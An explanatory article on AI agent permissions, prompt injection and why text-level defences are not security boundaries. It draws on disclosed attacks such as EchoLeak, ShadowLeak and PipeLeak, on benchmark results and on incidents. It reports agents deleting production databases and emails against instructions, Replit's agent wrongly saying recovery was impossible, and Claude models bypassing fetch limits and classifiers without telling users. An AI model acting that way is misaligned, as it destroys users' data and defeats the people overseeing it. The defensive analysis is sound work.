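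Meta acknowledges that the exception for supervised agents also has a weakness, because people may approve a warning without thinking. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request among their ordinary permission prompts, and only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic was comparing people with its own automatic reviewer, so it had an interest in the result, but the figure is low enough to cast doubt on any design that relies on frequent approvals.

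Both rules also leave out how many records an agent can reach, so a developer who has checked the combinations still has to count them. The shop's SQL agent and the agent that can reach three orders, for example, get the same mark for access to private data.

### The PocketOS deletion

Neither rule would have flagged an April 2026 case, because no attacker was involved. A coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses to manage bookings and payments. About 30 hours later, its founder, Jer Crane, published an account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database.

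The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found mismatched credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed the holder to delete live data. A single call deleted the production volume in nine seconds. Project rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless asked.

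The backups on the same volume also appeared to be gone, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, but the businesses had already worked that Saturday without it.

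Crane, the customer, writes that every Railway token gives full access. Abdelwahab responds for Railway that it already offered tokens limited to a single workspace or project, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. They agree that this token reached everything in the account and that Railway's interface deleted the volume immediately. A token limited to staging would have kept the mistake there. A token for the live project might not have helped, because the narrower tokens, as Abdelwahab describes them, restrict the holder to a workspace or project but don't limit what the holder can do inside it.

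Railway now holds deletions made through this interface for 48 hours, as its dashboard already did. The same mistake can be undone during that time, but an account-wide token still gives access to the whole account.

After a similar deletion in July 2025, Replit, a programming platform, limited the data its agent could reach. The agent had deleted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles belonging to SaaStr, a community for software businesses. According to SaaStr, its team had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters during a freeze on changes. The preview and live versions of SaaStr's app shared one database, which the team hadn't realised, so the agent had been working on live data. The agent also told the team, wrongly, that recovery was impossible. Replit then separated the two databases. According to its documentation, agent sessions now connect to the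 development database, where the same mistake would destroy test data.

### What narrower tools cost

If a batch of kettles is faulty, the shop's staff will want to know which customers bought one. The SQL agent can answer in a single query, but the lookup tool is almost useless for this. Developers can add a function for each question they expect, but much of an agent's value comes from answering unexpected ones. Willison, who has spent years warning about these attacks, reports getting enormous value from coding agents with as few restrictions as possible.

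Patil and colleagues found no general way around this trade-off. A developer who works out the permissions for each task by hand gets strong guarantees, but only for those tasks. A model can choose permissions for any task, but it can choose wrongly. Combining the two approaches was an open problem when they wrote in 2024. OpenAI warns that controls that interfere with legitimate work may push users towards tools with less oversight, and suggests starting with a narrow purpose and widening access as evidence accumulates. Its head of security, Dane Stuckey, recommends Lockdown Mode only for people at elevated risk, because it removes some functions.

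Limiting an agent's permissions hinders some tasks more than others. An agent can help a customer with a late parcel while seeing only that customer's orders, and PocketOS's domain token didn't need permission to delete databases. Open-ended work is harder to restrict because nobody can list the necessary permissions beforehand, but the developer can leave one permission broad and tighten the others. For example, an agent that searches for buyers of faulty kettles could have read access to all 200,000 records, provided that it reads no text written by outsiders, can't change anything, and can send its results only to the member of staff who asked. For coding agents, Willison recommends credentials for non-production accounts with strict spending limits, so that the agent can still run any command but a stolen key is of little use to a thief.

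## Trigger source: what causes a call, and how prompt injection causes an unauthorised one

The mail server delivers the office assistant's email whether the user asked the assistant to send it to Alice or a sentence in the quarterly report led the model to send it to a stranger. A smaller blast radius limits what the stranger can gain, but distinguishing the authorised email from the unauthorised one requires knowing what led to each.

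The user normally reads a chat reply before anything happens as a result, but the host can run a tool call as soon as it arrives unless the developer requires someone to review it first. The user may find out about the call only from the assistant's closing summary, if the summary mentions it.

### Five trigger sources

| Trigger source | Example | What it can authorise |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | The user wants Alice to have the quarterly report | The email to Alice and the steps it requires, such as the search |
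| Text in a tool result | A file contains a request for a copy | Nothing, though it can supply details such as a file name |
| A scheduled or incoming event | The host starts the assistant every Monday at nine, or whenever an email arrives | Whatever the person who set up the schedule or rule allowed |
| Another agent | A planning agent gives the assistant part of a larger job | At most what the planning agent's own user allowed |
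| The model's own initiative | While searching, the assistant archives some old files | Nothing |

The right-hand column follows from the definition of authorisation, under which only the user's request and the operator's rules can authorise a call. For instance, an incoming email may start the assistant, but this gives the sender no right to choose what the assistant does next. Starting a run is still useful to an attacker, who can pick a time when nobody is watching.

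Most calls have more than one source. The email to Alice comes from the user's request, but the attachment depends on a file name from a search, and the model chose the wording. Sources can also be hard to tell apart. A message from another agent reaches the model as text, and may repeat an instruction that the other agent picked up from a web page. The user's own action can also mislead an investigator. The Hacker News (2026) reported on three flaws in Microsoft Copilot Personal, patched that August, that let a single click on a crafted link pull data from the victim's connected apps without the victim knowing what the click would request.

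The text that causes a call may not be the most recent text in the conversation. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) points out that an agent may carry out several searches and reads before it uses an address or action that first appeared in a much earlier tool result. An investigator who looks only at the step before a suspicious email could therefore miss the text that led to it.

### Why an induced call may not be a permitted one

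The request to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice is also the main example in that paper. The search returns a file name, and the file contains a line asking for a copy to be sent to a stranger. Both come from tool results and can shape the next call. The file name fills in a detail the user left open, which the paper calls runtime instantiation. The line in the file adds a recipient the user never mentioned, which the paper calls authority expansion.

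A rule that tool results must never influence calls would stop both, and the assistant could not do its job. The user doesn't know the file name, which is why the user asked for a search. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* therefore asks whether the user's request supports the call, and allows outside text to influence it. In simplified notation, with U as the user's request, c as a proposed call and O as an earlier tool result:

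Induced(c, O) does not imply Permitted(c, U)

Violation(c) = Execute(c) and not Permitted(c, U)

In the full version, permission also depends on the legitimate steps the agent has already completed. For example, once a search has found the right report, the agent is allowed to attach it even though the user never named the file.

If the host discards the email to the stranger, no violation has occurred, however strongly the planted line influenced the model. A violation does not require an attacker, since an unauthorised call the model makes on its own initiative also meets the definition. The paper counts a violation as a successful injection only when an untrusted tool result induced it.

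Whether a call is authorised then depends on what the user permitted, which a one-sentence request often leaves unclear. The user probably wouldn't mind if the assistant converted the report to another format. It is less clear whether the user would want it to choose between two drafts. The paper excludes cases where the user tells the agent to carry out any instructions it finds in outside content, because the user has handed over the decision. It includes cases where outside text supplies details but the user's request still fixes the kind of action, its target and its effect. Many ordinary requests fall between these. A user who writes "do what Alice asks in her last email" has let Alice choose the action, but presumably wouldn't expect her to ask for the salary list. The paper's defence, a program that reviews calls before they run, has to classify such cases and can get them wrong.

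### From planted text to an effect

An injection that ends in an unauthorised email passes through four stages:

| Stage | What happens in the example | What the stranger has gained |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | The host adds the report, including the planted line, to the model's input | Nothing |
| Proposal | The model forms a request to email the report to the stranger | Influence over the model's output |
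| Execution | The host hands the message to the mail server | A message on its way |
| Effect | The report lands in the stranger's mailbox | The report |

A planted instruction does no harm while it is only text in the model's input, and neither does the tool call that the model proposes until it is executed. A check immediately before execution can therefore stop the attack even when every earlier defence has failed. Operators can sometimes also add a delay after execution, as Railway did when it began holding deletions for 48 hours.

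*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* counts an attack as successful only if a call produces an outside effect that the user didn't authorise. It excludes cases where the agent only reads or discusses the planted text, forms a malicious plan, or proposes a call that the software rejects.

It also leaves out unauthorised reads that have no outside effect of their own. That is reasonable for counting damage, but lenient. If a planted line leads the assistant to open the salary folder, nothing has left the company, but the salaries are now in the model's input and a later call could send them out. No check on tool calls will catch a planted line that leads the assistant to summarise a bad contract as a good one and the user to sign it.

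### Added calls and altered arguments

An attacker can add a tool call or change an argument in one the user wanted. Suppose the user asks the model to send one email to Alice. The attacker could add a call that sends a second email to a stranger, or change the recipient argument so that the only email goes to the stranger instead of Alice.

An added call is often easier to notice than an altered argument, because the task doesn't call for it. If an injection changes only the recipient of a message, the assistant still searches, reads and sends one message, as the user asked. A program that checks only which tools the assistant uses would miss the change. To catch it, the program would have to examine the recipient and work out where the address came from. The same applies to the account number in a payment or the file attached to a message.

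To catch altered arguments, *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* distinguishes an address that a tool result merely contains, as in a list of contacts, from one that appears in a request, such as to forward the report to that address. The software treats the first as ordinary data. It treats the second as part of an action proposed by an outsider, and records the tool, the argument and the value. It keeps this record even if the address later appears in an ordinary-looking place, because otherwise an attacker could make an address look legitimate by having the agent come across it twice.

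Searching for suspicious instructions doesn't help against a false fact. If a stranger has changed Alice's entry in the company directory, the assistant reads a normal entry that contains no instruction and sends the report to the wrong person. A human secretary would probably do the same. The company can prevent such changes by controlling who may edit the directory.

### The confused deputy

Programs misused valid authority on behalf of outsiders long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the language and wrote them to a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file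 there.

The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the records.

The user had no right to change the billing file but could do so through the compiler. Hardy explains that the compiler held authority from both its user and its own licence, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given file. In today's terms this was an altered argument, because writing debugging output was a normal part of the compiler's work and only the file name was wrong.

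Hardy considered several repairs. The compiler could have refused to write debugging output to its own directory, but some people had legitimate reasons to put files there. It could have kept a list of sensitive files, but somebody would have had to update the list for every new file. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which both identify a file and grant the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability instead of a file name, and a user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

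An assistant with a mailbox is a similar deputy. It holds the user's login, and a stranger without that login can get the assistant to use it by writing a sentence that the assistant reads. The assistant is harder to fix than the compiler. The compiler's programmer knew which lines of code wrote statistics and which wrote debugging output, and could attach the right authority to each. The assistant's calls all come from one sequence of tokens that mixes the user's words with the stranger's.

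David C, a technical director at the NCSC, calls language models "inherently confusable" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He accepts that developers can fix a classical confused deputy but argues that they can only reduce the risk when the deputy is a language model. Developers should assume that an attacker who reaches the model could do as much harm as one with direct access to its tools.

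The same article recommends reducing a model's privileges to those of the person whose information it is processing, a rule that came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. This resembles Tymshare's command for choosing an authority, provided the host, not the model, makes the switch. The rule is strict, because an assistant that has just read a stranger's email would have only the stranger's rights, so it couldn't send Alice the report until the host removed that email from its input or started afresh.

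### Where the comparison with SQL injection holds

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types part of a command into a website form. If the site pastes that text into its own command, the database runs the attacker's part too. David C notes that one innocent-looking field can let an attacker read or change the whole database.

Prompt injection resembles this because in both cases someone who should only supply data manages to supply an instruction. David C gives the example of a recruiter whose software asks a model to score job applications. An applicant hides a line in a CV, and the model treats the line as part of its instructions. MITRE's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), the official record of a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, also classes the flaw as command injection, which it defines as a failure to neutralise "special elements used in a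 command".

A database has fixed rules about what counts as a command, and developers can use parameterised queries to keep the command separate from the user's values. The database then cannot run anything a customer types into a form as a command. A language model's input has no such separation, so a polite sentence with no unusual characters can redirect the model. Blocking known attack phrases doesn't solve this, because an attacker can keep rewording the request. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

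Parameterised queries only partly protect a database. If a customer of the online shop types in somebody else's order number, the query correctly treats it as a value and returns the order, unless the database also checks whose order it is. A model that perfectly separated instructions from data would have the same weakness. It would ignore the line asking it to send a copy to a stranger, but would still send the report to a false address in the directory.

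Companies are now adding language models to most kinds of software, and David C also worries that a wave of breaches could follow, as it did with SQL injection. People first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, when a great many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. Safer defaults became normal only after about a decade of data leaks. The model itself has no equivalent of the parameterised query, so David C recommends using ordinary software to limit what the whole system can do.

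### Three disclosed attacks

The EchoLeak vulnerability affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. Researchers at the security company Aim found it in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that the attacker only had to send the victim an email. When the victim later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved this email along with internal documents. Copilot's reply included the address of an image on an outside server, and that address contained confidential data. The chat program loaded the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker.

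Copilot had no tool for sending email, so an administrator who reviewed its list of tools would have seen no way for data to get out. Execution happened in the chat program instead. Several safeguards also failed. A classifier meant to detect injections missed the email, which looked like business correspondence, and a filter that removed outside links missed one way of writing them. The chat program could load images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft service that would fetch other addresses on request. That restriction was outside the model, so text could not override it, but it failed because the approved service acted as another confused deputy.

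Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim published its findings on 11 June, and found no sign that anyone had used it against customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5.

ShadowLeak, a vulnerability found by the security company Radware, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email led the agent to look for sensitive information in the inbox and then visit a web address containing that information. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the victim's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have recorded nothing. Radware reported the problem in June 2025, and OpenAI had fixed it by early August, according to The Record.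 Radware saw no attacks on real users.

CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) covered two findings by Capsule Security. One of them, PipeLeak, was in Agentforce, which Salesforce sells to companies for handling customers. Many of these companies have public sales enquiry forms that anybody can fill in without an account. Text in such a form led an agent to look up customer records and email them to an outsider. The text added both calls, using tools that the company had deliberately given the agent. Capsule found no limit on how much data the agent would send, according to Claw Times, a security news site. Salesforce said it had fixed the scenario that Capsule described, and that a person now has to confirm an agent's emails by default.

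### How AgentDojo and InjecAgent test for injection

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, lets researchers run attacks like these against simulated services in four settings: a bank, a Slack workspace, a travel service and an office. Each attack test combines a user's task with an attacker's goal. In a typical test, the user might want the agent to pay a bill while the attacker wants it to send money to a different account. The test plants the attacker's text in something the agent reads while working on the user's task.

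The tools change simulated data, so a program can inspect the result afterwards. It gives separate answers to two questions, whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker's goal came about. From these, researchers calculate three figures:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks completed when nobody is attacking.
- Utility under attack is the share completed when the planted text is present.
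- Attack success rate is the share of attack tests in which the attacker's goal came about.

Attack success rate and utility only make sense together, because an agent that refuses every request scores zero on both. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* used 92 AgentDojo user tasks and 882 attack tests, and ran each attack test with four framings of the planted text, for 3,528 attack runs. All four framings had the same goal, so the result depended less on any one wording. A run counted as a successful attack if the harmful effect happened, even if the agent then crashed.

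InjecAgent, also from 2024, is a simpler test in which the attacker aims either to harm the user directly or to steal private data. It gives a model a prepared tool result with planted text and checks whether the model then requests the attacker's call. It therefore mostly measures the proposal stage, while AgentDojo follows an attack through to its effect. A host that rejected every unauthorised email would do well in AgentDojo but would not change a model's InjecAgent score.

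Both can make a crude defence look better than it is if the user's task never requires the agent to act on what somebody else has written. A newer test, AgentDyn, includes tasks in which the right next step depends on other people's replies or on information the agent finds along the way. A defence that ignores everything in tool results will fail many of those tasks.

An attack success rate also measures only whether the attacker's goal was achieved. If the office assistant ignored a planted line, sent Alice the report and then deleted some old emails without being asked, the attack success rate would stay at zero.

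### Overreach without an attacker

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had a similar problem on 23 February 2026. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts how Yue connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to a real email account, asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and told it to take no action until instructed. The same set-up had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but the real inbox was much larger. The software seems to have lost the instruction to wait when it condensed the conversation to fit the model's input, and the agent began deleting emails. Yue could not stop it by phone and had to run to the computer.

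This incident involved no planted text, so even a perfect injection detector would have found nothing. Yue's rule existed only as text in the model's input, so it stopped having any effect once that text was gone. The PocketOS deletion two months later also involved no attacker.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tried to measure how often this kind of overreach happens. They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, and expanded them into 286 tasks. Each task has an "authorisation contract", which contains the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and a list of actions that would exceed the instruction. In one task, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. An agent that posts a reply from the user's account has exceeded its instructions, even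 if it also finds the error.

The researchers ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort, each in three agent programs, for 6,864 runs in total. They left the forbidden actions technically possible, so that only the agent's behaviour decided the outcome. A simulated user could answer questions.

| Runs | Share that exceeded the user's instructions |
|---|---|
| All runs | 19.2% |
| Best combination of model, effort and program | 10.5% |
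| Worst combination | 26.6% |
| Low reasoning effort | 19.3% |
| High reasoning effort | 19.1% |
| With a planted injection (87 matched pairs of tasks) | 17.6% |
| With an ordinary pressure (the same pairs) | 23.5% |
| Agent asked the user before finishing | 14.0% |
| Agent didn't ask before finishing | 21.6% |

The share was 19.1% among completed tasks, almost the same as overall, and combinations that completed more tasks were no better at staying within their instructions. In one failed run, an agent looking for a sales target searched outside its workspace and opened a private finance file before running out of steps.

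To compare injection with ordinary causes of overreach, the researchers used matched versions of tasks. One version contained a planted injection, while the other had an ordinary complication, such as a vague instruction or a tempting item just outside the task. All four models and all three agent programs overreached more often with the ordinary complication, although the gap was not statistically significant for every one.

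The 19.2% is not an estimate for everyday use. Zhang and colleagues built their tasks around situations where agents had already gone wrong, which would tend to raise the figure. But they looked only for the actions listed in each contract, so they may have missed others. The tasks were also limited to five minutes. A language model judged the runs, but a human reviewer agreed with it about overreach in 97% of a sample of 100.

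The experiment doesn't establish that asking the user caused the lower rate. Agents may ask more often in tasks where they would have behaved well anyway. The simulated user also refused every proposal that went too far, but a busy person might approve some of them.

Real systems have shown similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of incident: Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of their own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case Claude Haiku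 4.5 told a local police department it had seen someone matching a description in a murder case.

Anthropic considers the impact minimal and the cases much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier in the year. Outsiders can't easily check this assessment, because Anthropic is judging its own product and withheld details to protect the organisations involved. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also changed the tool layer by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations.

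The link-shortening cases matter most for designing boundaries. The fetch tool's limits were in software, as they should be, but Claude got past them without an attacker's help. A developer who tests a restriction only against planted text could miss a gap that an agent finds while trying to finish its task.

Injection is still a serious problem, even though these cases suggest it isn't the only one. An agent that overreaches by itself usually does something related to its task, such as deleting emails when the user wanted a tidier inbox. An attacker can choose the most damaging action available and keep rewriting the text until it works. Zhang and colleagues' tasks use fixed injections, so they don't capture this. Yue lost emails and PocketOS's customers lost a day's bookings, whereas neither EchoLeak nor ShadowLeak has any known victims. But people notice a missing database within hours,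 while a company whose data left through OpenAI's servers might never have found out.

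## What text-level defences achieve, and why they are not a boundary

A developer who learns that a line in the quarterly report can redirect the office assistant will probably start by instructing the assistant to ignore any commands it finds in files. This quick, easy change is one of several text-level defences, which work on the model or on the text it reads. Developers can also put markers around untrusted text, run classifiers on the model's inputs and outputs, and train the model to give outsiders' instructions less weight. In some tests that developers published in 2026, these defences held the attack success rate to a fraction of a percent.

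### Rules and markers

A rule in the system prompt changes how likely the model is to produce particular outputs. The model is trained to follow such text, so a ban on emailing strangers makes it less likely to try to email one. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model from July, safety instructions in the system prompt of the company's chat service improved how the model handled harmful requests.

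Text-level rules can fail because the model also interprets them. While monitoring its own staff's use of Opus 5, Anthropic found a case in which a near-final version had clear instructions not to fetch web pages through the command line. When a page wouldn't load through the approved tool, the model mentioned the rule in its written reasoning, then argued that a strict reading would be absurd. It fetched the page through the command line and didn't tell the user. No attacker was involved. An earlier version of Opus 5 tried to search the web from inside a sandbox, but the sandbox didn't have the weakness the model was trying to use, and no argument could have changed that. Anthropic saw attempts to get around classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

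Markers are labels that the host puts around untrusted text. The host inserts one label before the quarterly report and another after it, and the system prompt tells the model to treat everything in between as data. An outsider who knows the closing label can put a copy of it in the file, so a careful host prevents forgery by generating a random label for each request. The model can then tell where the file ends, but it still has to read the contents to do its job, and whether it acts on a sentence it finds there depends on its training. Markers therefore lack the guarantee of a parameterised query, which prevents a database from running the supplied values as commands.

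### Classifiers on the way in and out

A classifier is a separate, usually small model that sorts text into categories such as "suspicious" and "harmless". Anthropic runs classifiers, which it calls probes, on tool results in many of its products. They flag content that looks like an injected instruction before the main model acts on it. In some products, users can also turn on auto mode, which adds a second classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls.

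Checking at both points helps because an email that looks harmless on arrival may still lead to a tool call that looks odd. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both layers independently. If each layer missed 5% of attacks and the misses were unrelated, only 0.25% would get past both. But the misses may well be related, because text subtle enough to pass as business correspondence may also lead to a call that resembles ordinary business.

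The measured benefit of probes varies widely. In Anthropic's coding tests, probes cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 5 by about two thirds. When the older Opus 4.8 operated a computer through its graphical interface, probes cut the rate only from 7.14% to 5.11%. The number of test scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded rose from seven to eight, presumably by chance.

A classifier has one advantage over a rule in the prompt: the host can refuse a call on its verdict, whatever the main model outputs. But that verdict depends on text an attacker may have written, as do the verdicts of authorisation systems that use a model as judge. The classifier in front of Microsoft's Copilot missed the EchoLeak email. A stricter classifier also produces more false alarms. If an assistant reads 1,000 documents a day and the classifier wrongly stops 1% of them, somebody has to deal with ten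 false alarms every day. False alarms can also lead a model to try to evade the classifier. When one wrongly blocked a test version of Opus 5 from submitting some code, the model worked out what had triggered it and looked for a way around it.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

OpenAI's Instruction Hierarchy research aims to make models distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted ones. Roughly, the operator's instructions rank above the user's, and both rank above anything in a tool result. The model is trained on conversations in which these instructions conflict, and learns to follow the higher-ranked one. It should then carry on with the user's request after reading the planted line in the quarterly report. The ranking is still a learned behaviour, and OpenAI calls robustness against these attacks "a hard, open problem".

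Training of this kind needs more attacks than people can write by hand. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to find attacks on its browser agent automatically. *GPT-Red* (2026) takes this much further with a model, also called GPT-Red, that OpenAI built to attack other models and keeps separate from the ones it sells. GPT-Red trained alongside a group of defending models. It earned a reward for causing a genuine failure, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and completing their original task. If resisting had been enough, a defender could have earned the reward by refusing everything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks.

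OpenAI then used attacks generated by GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. It reports that this made the model much more resistant without reducing its ordinary abilities.

### The published record

Injection still worked often in February 2026, according to figures VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding environment, none of the 200 attempts succeeded.

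By July the figures had improved a great deal. Gray Swan, a security company, built a benchmark with the British and American government AI institutes and several developers. It has 28 scenarios in which planted text tries to make an agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data or moving money. The attacks came from a competition, and the testers kept 1,130 that worked well across different models. Anthropic published these results, with extended reasoning switched on for every model:

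| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic's lead is more convincing because it tested its own models without extra safeguards and the other models through their public services, which may have had safeguards. But the benchmark is a fixed collection of attacks, and Anthropic warns that a model can do well against known attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones.

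For that reason, Anthropic also runs tests in which attackers refine their attempts. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded with extended reasoning on and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The safeguards were probes in the first two rows and auto mode in the third.

| Setting | Scenarios and attempts | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
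|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 7.03% (23) | 0.56% (13) | 0.18% (4) |
| Graphical computer use | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 7.14% (7) | 0.54% (1) | 0.25% (1) |
| Web browser | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 31.5% (81) | 3.70% (11) | 0% (0) |

The coding attacker had trained against earlier models, so its methods may have suited Opus 4.8 better than Opus 5. That could account for part of the improvement in the first row.

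The zero success rate for browser attacks attracted the most attention. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasted it with OpenAI's admission the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved. Browser agents are an attractive target because, as Anthropic points out, they can open addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files. The model achieved the zero rate only with auto mode on; without it, 3.7% of attempts succeeded. Anthropic's Cowork product runs the probes even when auto mode is off, but the company didn't test that configuration.

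Opus 5.5 followed in September. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test the company reported, but the same summary warns that it is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. The cheaper Haiku 5.5 came out in October. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it largely matched Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers, but did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, mostly in graphical computer use. A company that switches to a cheaper model may therefore unintentionally weaken its defences against injection, but the switch doesn't affect a host's check of recipients against a directory.

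Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the company's newest models in November. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, but they are meant to stop users from misusing the model, which is a different problem from outsiders misdirecting it. The figures for Opus 5 can't be applied to Fable 5.2 either, because resistance to injection doesn't reliably rise with general ability. In the browser test without safeguards, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5, compared with 0.93% against the less capable Sonnet 5.

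OpenAI's own figures look better than the ones Anthropic published for its models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, a term that usually means attacks typed into the conversation. It also scored above 97% on several of OpenAI's tests with planted text. On the Gray Swan benchmark, single attempts against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, about sixty times the rate for GPT-Red's direct injections. The tests measure different things, so the comparison is loose. But OpenAI had trained Sol on GPT-Red's attacks, and a model is likely to do best against the attacker used in its training.

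Google has published fewer comparable results. VentureBeat found no absolute success rates for Gemini 3. Gray Swan's benchmark covers Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Anthropic cautions that the result isn't directly comparable because competitors had attacked that model while developing the attacks.

### What happens after 200 attempts

Suppose each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, regardless of how the others turn out. Each one then fails with probability 0.995, and all 200 fail with probability 0.995^200, which is about 37%. So the probability that the attacker succeeds at least once is

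1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 63%

A defence that cuts the success rate per attempt from 0.5% to 0.05% lowers an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts from about 63% to about 10%. With 2,000 attempts, the chance is back at 63%. In this simple model, making the defence ten times better forces the attacker to try ten times as often, which may be a lot of work for a person but easy for a program.

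Real attack attempts aren't independent. If they were, the 17.8% success rate per attempt against Opus 4.6 would have risen above 78.6% by the eighth attempt and reached almost 100% by the thirtieth. The measured rate was still 78.6% after 200 attempts. The 17.8% is probably an average over scenarios that differ greatly in difficulty, with attacks succeeding quickly in some and never in others. The percentages would fit attacks succeeding in 11 of 14 scenarios without safeguards and 8 of 14 with them. Anthropic used 14 scenarios in its computer-use test of Opus 5.

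In that later test the successes were even more concentrated. A rate of 0.54% over 2,800 attempts means about 15 successes, and all of them came from one scenario, while the other 13 each withstood all 200 attempts. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the successes would probably have been spread over about nine scenarios.

The simple formula therefore overstates the risk to a typical deployment. But an average is little help to a company that doesn't know which kind it has. If its assistant resembles the scenario where attacks succeeded, about 7.5% of attempts will succeed, which is 14 times the published rate.

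Attackers can also spread their attempts across many assistants. Anthropic notes that a single piece of text planted on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it. If 100,000 agents read such a page and the attack works 0.2% of the time, it will hijack 200 of them on average, even if the attempts aren't independent.

### The argument that a low rate is not a boundary

Much of the case for putting security in the tool layer comes down to a short argument:

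1. A security boundary has to hold against inputs that somebody has chosen in order to defeat it.
2. Text-level defences make it less likely that such an input succeeds, but don't rule it out.
3. Attackers can try again, and can change their text after each failure.
4. So a text-level defence is not a security boundary, however low its measured success rate.

The demand in the first premise goes back to Anderson. A check that compares recipients with the company directory meets it, at least for this one kind of harm. Rewording the planted line doesn't help an attacker, because the check reads only the recipient's address, and a stranger's address isn't in the directory. No one has to estimate the check's success rate, but its code must be correct and nothing must bypass it, and someone has to verify both.

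The browser test comes closest to showing that a text-level defence can make the remaining risk negligible, with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what agents encounter on the web, that result would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with attacks succeeding in up to 2.3% of all such situations. Anthropic's testers chose the scenarios, however, so they weren't a random sample. More testing can lower that upper limit for the kinds of attack tested, but it can't cover attacks nobody has thought of yet.

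An attack success rate depends on the attacker as much as on the model. OpenAI had human testers and GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in the same set of scenarios. The humans succeeded in 13% of them and GPT-Red in 84%. The human result alone would have made the model look fairly safe.

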